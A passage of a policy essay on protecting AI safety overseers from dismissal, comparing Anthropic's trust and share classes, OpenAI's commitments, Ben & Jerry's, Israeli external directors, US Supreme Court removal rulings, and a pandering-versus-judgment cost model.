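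VAALCO Energy, a Texas oil company, tried to keep this protection without the staggered elections. It had gone back to electing every director each year, but its charter and bylaws still allowed removal only for cause. When some shareholders wanted to replace the board in 2015, the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled the restriction invalid. VAALCO's argument that about 175 other companies had similar rules did not persuade the judge.

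Suppose the hypothetical company elects all seven directors every year, the committee's chair is one of them, and the founder has 60 percent of the votes. After the VAALCO ruling, a promise in the charter never to remove the chair over a safety decision would not bind the founder. In most private companies, the founder could remove the chair immediately by signing a written consent. A contract might require the company to compensate the chair, but it would not keep the chair on the board.

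The company could stagger its board. That would protect all seven directors, including any who were lazy or reckless, and would do little for a chair whose term ended in two months.

A special class of shares is more precise. If a charter gives one class the right to elect a particular director, only the holders of that class can remove that director without cause. The invented company could issue a single share that has no claim on profits but carries the right to elect the chair, and give it to an independent trust. The founder's 60 percent would then not be enough to remove the chair without cause. The founder also could not weaken the special share just by amending the charter, because a change that harms the rights of one class generally needs that class's approval.

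But the trust could dismiss the chair for any reason, so the chair's safety would depend on the trustees resisting pressure. The founder could also try to add four friendly directors to the board, or sell the company to a buyer who would cancel the special share. The charter therefore has to fix the trust's proportion of board seats and give the trust a say in any sale, or at least advance notice of it.

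### The trust's share in Anthropic

Anthropic uses this method. It completed its stock market listing on November 20, selling shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Its prospectus, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes five classes of stock. The single Class T share gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) its power over four of the seven board seats. That share has no claim on profits and no expiry date, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

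If those four directors voted for an eight-week delay and the other three voted against it, the delay would stand, and neither investors nor founders could dismiss the four for it. A cautious director at Anthropic is therefore well protected from the people who would lose money, but can still be dismissed at will by the trustees, who need one another's votes every year.

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) noted that one of the trust's four board seats has an additional approval requirement. If that approval can be refused, the trust freely chooses only three of the seven directors, which is less than a majority.

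An empty seat has a similar effect. In October, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) pointed out that the trust had not replaced Jay Kreps, a director who resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. So for several months the trust was entitled to choose a majority of the board but had not done so.

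Managers have no vote on who becomes a trustee, but Zinner explains that the trustees must notify the board's nominating committee before they appoint someone. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee, which is allowed because the trust's control of the board exempts Anthropic from a stock exchange rule that the committee be independent. She could use the notice to raise a useful objection to a poor candidate, or to lobby against a strict one.

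The charter that loops read also required Anthropic to tell the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. An earlier charter gave the trust five calendar days' notice before a sale of stock with half or more of the voting power, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. The trust could call four directors in that time, but it could hardly investigate a buyer.

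### Who can end the trust

Anthropic's charter protects the trust's share, while a separate trust agreement governs the trust itself. In the September 2026 charter, loops found that converting the Class T share to ordinary stock needed the trust's consent and a supermajority of several other classes. But people who can rewrite the trust agreement can change who the trustees are, or what the trustees may do with the share, without converting it.

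For about three years outsiders could not read that agreement. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, on terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. On October 22, 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*, a translated *Wall Street Journal* article, still called the trust opaque. Four days later Anthropic filed the trust and founder agreements with its prospectus, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026). The filing answers the complaint about secrecy but not the objection that other people can overrule the trust.

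Before the listing, a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust, according to Fortune (2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the October prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees vote through Class E stock, which goes to all staff except the co-founders and carries votes only on certain matters.

Outside investors can do much less on their own. The founders now hold 50.1 percent of the general vote and the ordinary shareholders hold the other 49.9 percent, so no supermajority of that vote can form without the founders. If ending the trust took three-quarters of the general vote, for example, the founders would need the support of about half of the ordinary shares.

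Employees could use their votes to support either the founders or the trust's directors. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff had no formal power over the board and had to threaten to resign. If Anthropic's founders wanted to release a model that the trust's directors had blocked, they could ask employees for their votes, and no one would have to leave. Employees who thought the directors were right could defeat the founders by refusing. Many employees own shares that a delay would make less valuable, but many also joined a company that advertised its caution. Rijo reported that employees lose their voting stock if they go to work for a competitor, so a rival cannot gain influence by hiring them. This also applies to employees who leave for a rival in protest.

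### What the founders gained

The founders' 50.1 percent comes from a single Class F share, which belongs to a company owned by seven co-founders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Issuing more stock does not dilute it. A majority of the seven directs its vote, so any four can decide, as Wise (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If the founders deadlock, the share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. It disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

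The share determines who fills the three board seats that the trust does not control, and the outcome of most other shareholder votes. Its purpose was to help insulate the founders from outside shareholders, according to people who spoke to The Information for *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

This protection covers founders whatever they decide. If Dario Amodei supports an eight-week delay, angry investors cannot vote him off the board. They also can't remove him if he opposes the delay, even if some of them think he is being reckless. Founders who care about safety can use this protection to make unpopular safety decisions, but an overseer may one day need to make such a decision against the founders.

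The trust's directors could respond by dismissing Amodei as chief executive, since a board appoints and removes a company's executives, but he might keep his influence over the other three seats. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters report in Ya Libnan, lists the ways a founder can lose a place in the group: quitting, dying, selling too many shares, or being removed for "cause." The list does not include disagreement, so the founders seem to have something close to for-cause protection within their group, while the trust's directors can lose their seats at any time.

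Amazon and Google, two large suppliers to Anthropic, own about 14.6 and 13.4 percent of the company. Their Class N shares have no general vote, so they cannot vote in board elections.

Once the founders' share disappears, Anthropic's board will split into three groups with three-year terms, KSL reported. By then, public shareholders will decide the general vote, and under Delaware's default rule they would need cause to remove the directors they elect. Someone who bought most of the ordinary stock could win at most three of the seven seats while the trust kept its share. The staggered terms would matter more if the trust's share also disappeared, because a buyer would then need at least two annual elections to win four seats.

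| Part of Anthropic's structure | Whom it protects | From whom | Who can still press them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust's share (Class T) | The four directors whom the trust elects | Investors and founders | The trustees, who can remove them |
| Founders' share (Class F) | The founders and the directors they choose | Outside shareholders | A board majority, which can dismiss founders as executives |
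| Employees' stock (Class E) | The trust | Founders acting without employees | Founders and employees acting together |
| Non-voting stock (Class N) | All the directors | Votes by Amazon, Google and other partners | The same partners, through supply and financing contracts |
| Staggered terms after the founders leave | Directors whom shareholders elect | A buyer who wants to replace the board at once | The same buyer, after two elections |

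Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This makes it hard for a shareholder to win a lawsuit over profits lost to a safety delay, but it doesn't affect how anyone votes.

The legal form does not require caution either. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque 2026) observes that leading AI companies all say they aim to benefit humanity, and directors can cite that aim to defend a release as easily as a delay. In Delaware, only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit against public benefit. In a listed company, they need 2 percent of the stock or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares, so thousands of investors could probably qualify. But an investor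 who sued for a longer delay would usually lose money if the suit succeeded.

### OpenAI's promises to two attorneys general

OpenAI has bound itself partly through promises to public officials. In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California let it reorganize its business as a public benefit corporation under the control of its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits registered in the state, and OpenAI says its beneficiaries are all of humanity.

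The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the commitments OpenAI made in return, which are the basis of the Safety and Security Committee's (SSC) power to halt a release. The committee must remain part of the nonprofit. Its chair may not sit on the business's board, but may attend all its meetings and must receive the information its directors regularly get. The nonprofit alone appoints the business's directors, and it can remove them.

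On safety and security questions, the directors of OpenAI's business may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This rule is stricter than the balance Anthropic's directors must strike. If the invented company had made the same promise, its directors could not count the $400 million in lost sales as a reason to release the model in March. A determined director could get around this by arguing that the money would have paid for safety research and so served the mission, though the argument would at least have to be about safety.

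Investors therefore cannot vote out the SSC's members, and neither can the managers whose releases the committee reviews. The members have less protection from the nonprofit's other directors, because none of the commitments Delaware published gives them a fixed term or limits the reasons for removing them.

The overlap between the two boards makes that gap more serious. If the same people sit on both, the nonprofit's directors would mostly be dismissing themselves if they used their power to dismiss the business's directors. They also spend much of their time on the business's revenue and fundraising, and may find it hard to set those concerns aside when they act for the nonprofit. OpenAI promised that within a year the nonprofit would have at least two directors, including the SSC's chair, who were not on the business's board.

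Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 appears to have met that deadline about a month early. But if the three committee members who sat on both boards have stayed, they can still outvote Christiano and the chair, Zico Kolter.

The appointment does not answer Not For Private Gain's criticism about the lack of oversight staff. Under the Delaware commitments, the nonprofit has access to the business's employees and receives "operational and programmatic support" from the business. The committee can therefore ask an engineer for help, but the engineer's manager works for the business and may need that engineer for the launch the committee is considering delaying. The committee would be better protected if it had its own staff.

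One advantage of OpenAI's promises over Anthropic's charter is that an official who owns no shares in the company has reason to enforce them. OpenAI must give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance. But attorneys general are elected politicians with many other duties, and one who cares about AI safety may have a successor who does not. They can also agree to change the terms. Fortune's June article included a prediction that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if the company's structure made a stock market listing difficult.

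### Can money and staff still leave?

Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, doubts that voting rules alone can restrain the profit motive. Even investors without votes can take their money elsewhere, and employees can leave. OpenAI's board faced this pressure in 2023. In *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026), a podcast about Anthropic's prospectus, Tallarita discussed what could make a safety commitment last when it conflicts sharply with profit.

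Anthropic needs money. Zinner puts its contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026. Google, which owns non-voting shares, has also promised financing, and Rijo reported that the contract lets Google tie the money to revenue targets. A long safety delay could make Anthropic miss such a target and lose the financing, even if no one at Google had complained about the delay or heard of it. Zinner cautions that such contracts do not show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure.

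Anthropic could easily absorb the $400 million that the eight-week delay costs the invented company. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, so that is a little over two days' revenue. But stopping all new releases for a year while competitors continued might leave Anthropic unable to pay for its computers, whatever its share structure.

Anthropic's defenders can reply that the listing has made it harder for investors to withdraw their money. A shareholder who dislikes a delay can sell, but another investor pays for the shares, and Anthropic keeps the roughly $117 billion it raised. A lower share price would still hurt employees and make the next fundraising more expensive. But that pressure would usually build over months, whereas Microsoft offered jobs to OpenAI's entire staff within a weekend.

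The prospectus also warned buyers that the company might make decisions that conflict with their financial interests. Earlier investors had similar notice. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by lawyers who designed the trust and published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explained that the trust would at first elect one of five directors, and later three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising targets. Investors who bought shares on those terms have weaker grounds for complaint when the trust uses its power, but that does not stop them from selling their shares.

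This reply is less convincing about staff and least convincing about the founders, who left OpenAI in 2020 to start their own company. If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei over a safety dispute, the other founders could leave with him, and investors would probably compete to fund them. The trust would then control a company without the people who made it valuable. OpenAI's directors were in a similar position on the Monday after they dismissed Altman.

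No publicly known decision has yet tested the trust in this way. Anthropic has restricted access to a model with strong hacking abilities and has chosen not to build image and video generators. But its own leaders made those decisions, which show that the founders will sometimes give up revenue, not that the trust could make them do so. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Its four current members are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; the national security expert Richard Fontaine; the physicist Christopher Stubbs; and Ben Bernanke, who made unpopular decisions from a protected post as head of the Federal Reserve.

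### Ben & Jerry's and its owners

The ice cream company Ben & Jerry's has tried for much longer to bind an owner to a social mission. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000 for $326 million, the contract created an independent board to protect that mission. Most of the board's members chose their own successors, and it could sue Unilever for breaking the agreement. Unilever kept control of the money and operations, and appointed the chief executive after consulting the board.

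The arrangement came under strain in 2021, when Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. In response, several American states sold or restricted their investments in Unilever. The next year Unilever sold the Israeli business to its local licensee, who kept selling there. The independent board sued, but a judge refused to block the sale because the board had not shown irreparable harm, the same obstacle that stopped the dismissed inspectors general. The two sides settled in December 2022.

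In November 2024 the independent board sued again, alleging that Unilever had blocked its statements about Gaza and threatened to dismantle the board. The board later accused Unilever of removing the chief executive, David Stever, over the brand's activism without the consultation the contract required. Jerry Greenfield, one of the two founders, resigned in September 2025, saying the company had lost its independence. Unilever said it had tried to hold a constructive conversation with him.

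In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business, including Ben & Jerry's, into a new company, Magnum. Magnum said that the chair of Ben & Jerry's board, Anuradha Mittal, no longer met the criteria for the post after an audit of the brand's charitable foundation. Mittal rejected the criticism. Magnum also introduced a nine-year limit on board service, which made Mittal and two other directors ineligible.

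An owner who cannot dismiss a director for disagreeing may still be able to force the director out by setting a new term limit that the director has already passed. Term limits are reasonable, and directors who had served more than nine years may well have needed replacing. To prevent owners from using term limits to remove directors who disagree, the invented company should make the rules on terms and eligibility as hard to change as the rules on removal, and apply any new limit only to future members.

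Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School named a 2026 paper, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, after this history. Fortune counted only three companies that had ever given guardians of a mission power over investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Fried and Reiter preferred Anthropic's design to OpenAI's because a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust. Critics of the trust consider this power its main weakness. Investors could use it to escape guardians who turn out to be foolish or political, but also guardians who are right about a danger.

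The dispute at Ben & Jerry's was about politics, so it is an imperfect guide to how an owner would react to an AI safety decision. But it shows how much an owner can do without dismissing anyone, by controlling budgets, executives and sales of parts of the business. The board's right to sue gave it bargaining power but did not stop the ice cream from being sold.

### Israel's external directors

Israeli law protects some directors from a controlling owner more directly than Delaware law does. Many Israeli companies have a controlling family or group, which could otherwise fill the board with friends and use the company's money for its own benefit. The law therefore generally requires a listed company to have at least two external directors with no ties to the controlling owner.

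The controlling owner cannot elect these directors alone. A candidate normally also needs a majority of the votes of the other, disinterested shareholders, unless opposition among them is very small. An external director serves for three years and may serve two more terms. The minority shareholders can keep the director for those later terms even if the controlling owner objects.

Shareholders or a court can remove an external director only on limited grounds, such as no longer meeting the legal qualifications or breaching the duty of loyalty to the company. Regulations limit the director's pay. For two years after the director leaves, the company and its controlling owner may not hire them or give them other benefits, which partly addresses the risk that a director will favor a prospective employer.

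Anthropic's founders would count as controlling owners under most definitions, so the Israeli system is a useful comparison. However, minority shareholders, who vote on the directors in that system, would be the wrong electorate for AI safety. They are good judges of whether a controlling family is taking their money, but they have no similar reason to support a delay that costs them money and protects other people. An AI company that copied the system exactly might end up with directors who were willing to oppose the founders but were also eager to release the model.

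The rules on removal and later employment would transfer better. Delaware's VAALCO ruling prevents a company without a staggered board from stating in its charter that directors can be removed only for cause, but a shareholder can generally bind itself on how it will vote. A trust that holds a special share could probably promise, in its trust agreement, to remove a director only for stated faults and never for a good-faith safety decision. At Anthropic, that would protect a cautious director from less cautious later trustees. It would also make it harder for careful trustees to remove a careless director, so they would need to take more care over whom they elect.

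## Can government AI overseers be protected from dismissal?

An overseer whom a company fires in breach of contract can sue. Congress can no longer give the heads of most federal regulators similar protection. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, for any reason. The same day, it let Federal Reserve governors keep their protection. The FTC ruling would almost certainly apply to a federal AI regulator.

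### From Humphrey to Slaughter

The Court had allowed Congress to protect FTC commissioners since 1935. Two years earlier, President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner, because he wanted someone friendlier to the New Deal. Roosevelt alleged none of the faults that the law required for a dismissal. Humphrey died before the case ended, but the justices unanimously ruled the dismissal illegal, which let his heirs claim his back pay. They reasoned that the commission did not use the president's power, because it filled in the details of laws and decided cases, which was closer to the work of a legislature or a court. They also thought that people who can be dismissed at will can't be relied on to resist the wishes of whoever can dismiss them. Congress went on to create dozens of agencies on the same model.

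In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, but in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) six of the nine Supreme Court justices sided with Trump and overruled the 1935 decision.

Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, began with the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to one president. No president can carry out the laws alone, so Congress creates officers to help, but the power they use is still the president's. Voters can hold the president responsible for how those officers use it only if the president can dismiss them. When officials use power badly, Roberts wrote, people know "whom to blame—and whom to fire." The FTC writes binding rules, decides whether companies have broken them and sues for penalties, and he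 counted all three as executive work. Slaughter had argued that Congress may limit dismissals whenever the limit is reasonable. Roberts replied that this rule would also let Congress take the Environmental Protection Agency and the Commerce Department out of the president's control.

Justice Sotomayor answered for the three dissenters that the Constitution has no provision on such dismissals, and that Congress and more than a dozen presidents had created agencies with this protection. She also pointed out that an agency's other protections depend on it. A president who can dismiss commissioners at will can get around a rule that reserves seats for the other party, and can end a seven-year term in its second year. The FTC now has only two members. Staggered terms also offer little protection, because a president could dismiss a majority of an unprotected board in a day instead of waiting years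 for terms to expire.

Justice Gorsuch voted with the majority but worried about the powers Congress had given these agencies when it expected them to be independent. The president now controls those powers and can veto any bill that would take them back. Congress has not yet created an AI regulator, so it can still decide how much power to give one, knowing that a president will control it.

### The exception for the Federal Reserve

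In August 2025 Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Fed governor whose term runs until 2038, over alleged false statements in mortgage agreements. No president had previously tried to dismiss a governor in the Fed's 111-year history. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five U.S. Supreme Court justices let her stay in office while her lawsuit continues, but they did not decide whether Trump may ultimately dismiss her.

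The law says only that the president may remove a governor "for cause," but the majority interpreted those words to include most of the protections an effective for-cause clause needs. Whether an alleged fault justifies removal depends on how serious it is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. Before the president decides, the governor must receive an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for responding. Courts can review the decision and, if the governor is likely to win, keep the governor in office during the case, which the judge refused to do for the dismissed inspectors general. The majority feared that without these protections, any past misstep could be used as a pretext for removal, and that governors would have this in mind when they voted.

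The Court treated the Fed differently because of its history. Congress chartered the First and Second Banks of the United States in 1791 and 1816. Both influenced monetary policy, and neither was under the president's full control. At the Second Bank, private stockholders appointed 20 of the 25 directors. Roberts, who wrote both opinions, considered the Fed a successor to these banks. Sotomayor, who joined him in Cook's case, asked in her *Slaughter* dissent why the principle should cover only monetary policy. Justice Barrett, who dissented in Cook's case, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).

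The research service suggests that judges considering other agencies may look for similar precedents from the founding era. Defenders of an AI regulator would have trouble finding one. They could argue instead that AI safety, like monetary policy, requires decisions that politicians will be tempted to put off until after an election, but that argument is about purpose, and the Court relied heavily on history.

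### A regulator inside the Commerce Department

Congress could still give the head of an AI regulator a fixed term, but the president could end that term early if the regulator used executive power, such as the power to block a release, fine a developer or write binding safety rules. This rules out a design that once had wide support. In 2023 Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed that an "independent oversight body" license AI developers, and industry leaders repeatedly endorsed the idea before Congress (Wilf-Townsend, 2026, *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*).

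The three main proposals now in Congress would each put a regulator in the Commerce Department, Hashim and colleagues reported in December. They are the FRONTIER Act, the draft SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The president could probably dismiss the regulator's head directly, whatever title a bill gave the position. If the courts decided that only the commerce secretary could do so, the president could dismiss a secretary who refused.

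### Three heads in four months

The federal government's AI testers already work under directors with little job security. Their center, long known as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belongs to the Commerce Department. In April 2026 the department hired a new director and fired him within days, according to ABC News. 24matins' *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s'en va* (2026) identified him as Collin Burns. Chris Fall took over the same month and resigned on July 20. Quartz (2026) reported that the department gave no reason and said it would announce a new director within weeks. Arvind Raman, who had started in June as head of the center's parent institute, became acting director.

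These departures are poor evidence that anyone was punished for an unpopular safety decision. Burns held the post for less than a week, which was hardly enough time to make one, and Fall may have left for other reasons. But a center that has had three heads in four months is in a weak position to defend a finding that the administration dislikes.

The White House has also taken more control of the center. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that in about April the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage the center. In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.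 A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Senator Budd's office had written to Kratsios and Cairncross in June to ask about the reported order to stop publishing test results.

Some people think the move could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money, according to ABC News. Its budget is only $10 million a year. Access to the president would help when the center finds a danger he is willing to act on, but it would not help much when he would rather keep a finding from the public.

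In June the House Science Committee approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would establish the center in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would make the center harder to abolish, but would not by itself protect its director from dismissal.

### What Congress can still protect

Congress may still be able to protect an overseer who only tests and reports. In *Slaughter*, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that some offices carry no executive power, and contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature." The Congressional Research Service points out that, in the Court's words, an agency uses executive power when it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties." A center that tests models with the developer's agreement and publishes the results does not obviously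 use executive power in this sense.

The case for protection would be stronger if the center left the Commerce Department and worked for Congress, as the Government Accountability Office does. The head of that office serves a single 15-year term, and the president cannot dismiss them without Congress. Nobody has tested this design for AI. One drawback is that an officer whom Congress can remove is not allowed to enforce the law, so the center could tell the public that a model was dangerous but could not stop its release.

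Protection for officials below the head of an agency still stands, but its future is less certain. Supreme Court rulings from 1886 and 1988 let Congress protect some lower-ranking officers, and civil service law protects most career staff. In October 2026, four months after *Slaughter*, a judge enforced that law for the prosecutor Maurene Comey. But the law firm Jones Day (2026) expects *Slaughter* to encourage arguments that the president may dismiss these people too. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that some of the majority's language was "exceptionally broad."

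A president can also weaken civil service protection without winning another court case. The law exempts jobs that involve making or advocating policy from that protection, and Gorsuch noted that a 2026 rule moved "tens of thousands" more jobs into that category. The exemption would more easily cover the person who decides whether a model bypasses its access limits often enough to justify an eight-week delay than the engineer who counts the bypasses, who would be hard to describe as a policymaker.

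Congress can also set rules for how an agency makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority to agree. Suppose a five-member AI commission needs four votes to approve the release of an advanced model, and two members vote for a delay. The president can dismiss both, but unless the law allows temporary appointments, the remaining three cannot approve the release until the Senate confirms at least one replacement, which could easily take eight weeks. If the commission instead needed four votes to stop a release, the same dismissals would leave it unable to stop any release.

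State agencies are better protected than federal ones. *Slaughter* concerns the president's powers, and each state's own law determines which officials its governor may dismiss. No president can dismiss California's attorney general for investigating an AI company. Congress could still override state AI laws, although none of the three main federal proposals would override stronger state laws.

### Would private verifiers be safer?

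The president cannot dismiss the staff of a private testing firm. Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, argues that *Slaughter* therefore strengthens the case for using private bodies to check AI companies. Supporters had mostly argued that such bodies could move faster than agencies and pay enough to hire scarce experts. Wilf-Townsend adds that they could give politicians less influence over technical judgments.

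Two disputes with Anthropic in 2026 illustrate the concern. In February the Defense Secretary labeled the company a supply chain risk after it refused certain contract terms, and a federal court blocked the move. In June, three days after Anthropic released its most capable models, Lutnick ordered it to block all foreign nationals from using them, which in practice meant blocking everyone. Anthropic said the order did not explain the security concern in detail. Outsiders could not see the evidence behind the order, and Anthropic had money at stake in the dispute.

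With private verifiers, officials would intervene mainly when granting or reviewing a license, rather than directing daily work. The law could require a formal process before the government ended a verifier's contract. Verifiers could also give Congress and the public an expert account to compare with the government's. Wilf-Townsend accepts that auditors tend to be lenient toward companies that choose and pay them, and that a badly designed private system could be worse than a good public agency. He also wants the government to keep final authority, partly because the Supreme Court may limit how much public power Congress can hand to private bodies.

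The most serious objection is that an administration can ignore a private finding. A reader raised it in a comment on Freedman's article in favor of private testers, noting that the Commerce Department had acted in June on a single reported way around the models' safeguards and would hardly have waited for private testers to agree. The opposite case is more worrying for safety. If a verifier found the fault in the invented company's model but the Commerce Secretary wanted a March release, the verifier would keep its license, but the company would release the model anyway.

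Congress could partly address this by giving findings legal effect. A verified finding of a listed danger might automatically delay a release for 60 days unless the secretary overrode it in writing and published the reasons. The president would still control the outcome through the secretary, which should reduce the constitutional risk. But a secretary who overrode a finding of a 2 percent chance of a $50 billion accident would have to take public responsibility for that risk. Congress would probably have to define the dangers itself to avoid giving a private firm too much power.

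### Britain and the European Union

Britain and the EU have no equivalent of *Slaughter*, but they have not given their AI overseers much protection from dismissal either.

| Body | Who appoints its head or members | Term | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|---|
| US center | The Commerce Department | None set by law | The department, and probably the president |
| UK AI Security Institute | Its parent ministry | None set by law | The ministry, within civil service and employment rules |
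| EU AI Office | The European Commission | None set by the AI Act | The Commission, within EU staff rules |
| EU scientific panel | The European Commission | Two years, renewable | Presumably the Commission, which also decides on renewal |

Britain's institute is part of a ministry and has no statute of its own. In February 2025 ministers changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name and shifted its focus toward crime and national security. They didn't need a vote in Parliament and could reorganize it again just as easily. Its staff are mostly better placed than their American counterparts, with a budget about eight times as large, by ABC News's figures. But the institute cannot block a release, so ministers can disregard its advice without removing anyone.

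The EU's AI Office has more power because it enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and its head is a Commission official. EU staff rules let the Commission transfer or even retire senior officials in the interests of the service. National governments have less control, because commissioners serve five-year terms and the EU treaties forbid them to take instructions from any government. No single government can dismiss the head of the AI Office, so a prime minister who wanted a model released would have to persuade the Commission.

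A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts advises the office. The AI Act forbids the panel's members to take instructions, and the panel can formally warn the office that a model poses a risk across the EU. The Commission then decides whether to act. The evidence from judges suggests that the panel's renewable two-year terms are a weak point.

### Lobbying the people who control the post

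A company cannot dismiss a government tester itself, but it can lobby a politician who has that power. Suppose a government center finds the fault in the invented company's model. The company tells the responsible minister that an eight-week delay would cost $400 million and let foreign competitors catch up. A month later, the minister replaces the center's director as part of a reorganization. The company never contacted the director, and nothing in the public record connects its lobbying to the director's replacement.

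Critics of the US center's new reporting arrangements similarly worry that officials could alter or mute its findings in deference to the technology industry, according to ABC News, though nobody has shown that this has happened. Wilf-Townsend expects the temptation to grow if a few companies come to account for much of the country's market value, prestige and government contracts. Such companies could use their wealth to win political favors that make them even richer. But companies don't always lobby for weaker oversight. OpenAI, for example, urged policymakers to give the US center more money and support.

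Independence from the president would not end this problem. Roberts argued in *Slaughter* that agencies free from presidential control often become more subservient to Congress, and companies lobby Congress too. Still, with removal protection, no single official could have dismissed a regulator over an unpopular decision, so a company would have had to persuade more people.

Congress could make private lobbying more visible without limiting the president's power to dismiss anyone. It could require the Commerce Secretary, and any other official who can remove the regulator's head, to publish every contact with a developer about a model under review within a week. Officials could still talk privately, as Nixon did with Arthur Burns. But if a director was removed soon after a developer had repeatedly called the secretary, journalists and members of Congress would know to ask whether the calls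 led to the removal.

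## What does insulation cost in accountability?

A rule that protects good overseers from dismissal also protects bad ones. Suppose the chair of the hypothetical safety committee misreads the February tests and puts the chance of an accident at 2 percent when it is really 0.02 percent. The expected damage is then $10 million, not $1 billion, and the eight-week delay wastes nearly all of the $400 million it costs. Under the draft clause, the company could not dismiss the chair for this mistake, because it was made in good faith.

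The clause would also protect a chair who delays every model out of habit and, unless somebody could prove the motive, one who approves every model in the hope of a job with the product team. The company may dismiss a chair who repeatedly fails to do the work, but an idle chair who attends every meeting and signs whatever managers submit looks much like a diligent one who found nothing wrong.

Making dismissal easier would help only if the people who could dismiss overseers could tell good decisions from bad ones. *Over-Accountability* (Gersen and Stephenson, 2023) describes situations in which rational but poorly informed citizens reward an official's bad decisions instead of the good ones, so that holding officials to account makes their decisions worse.

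### Pandering or judgment

*The Politician and the Judge* (Maskin and Tirole, 2004) models this problem mathematically. Its politicians have to win re-election and its judges do not, but much of the reasoning applies to any post that people can lose by being unpopular. In a simplified version, let *p* be the chance that the popular choice is right, and *q* the chance that the overseer shares the public's aims and knows the right choice. An overseer who always panders to the public is right with chance *p*, while an insulated overseer, who follows their own judgment, is right with chance *q*.

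If *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.8, the insulated overseer gets 80 of 100 decisions right and the panderer gets 60. If *p* is 0.9 instead, the panderer gets 90 right and the insulated overseer still gets 80. In that case the company hardly needs an overseer, since its staff could make the popular choice by themselves.

This count treats every mistake as equally bad. Suppose the popular choice is to release the model. A panderer always releases it, so all the panderer's mistakes are wrong releases, while an insulated overseer makes both wrong releases and wrong delays. In the invented company, a wrong delay costs $400 million. A wrong release causes $1 billion in expected damage but saves the $400 million a delay would have cost, so its net cost is $600 million. If the chance of an accident were 5 percent instead of 2 percent, the net cost would be $2.1 billion. The table gives the average loss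 per decision when *q* is 0.8.

| Chance that release is right (*p*) | Cost of a wrong release | Average loss with a panderer | Average loss with an insulated overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | $400 million | $160 million | $80 million |
| 0.9 | $400 million | $40 million | $80 million |
| 0.9 | $600 million | $60 million | $84 million |
| 0.9 | $2.1 billion | $210 million | $114 million |

The insulated overseer does better when a wrong release does more than *p*(1 − *q*) / [*q*(1 − *p*)] times as much harm as a wrong delay. When *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.8, that threshold is 2.25. The invented company passes it when the chance of an accident rises above 2.6 percent. At 2 percent, the panderer still does slightly better.

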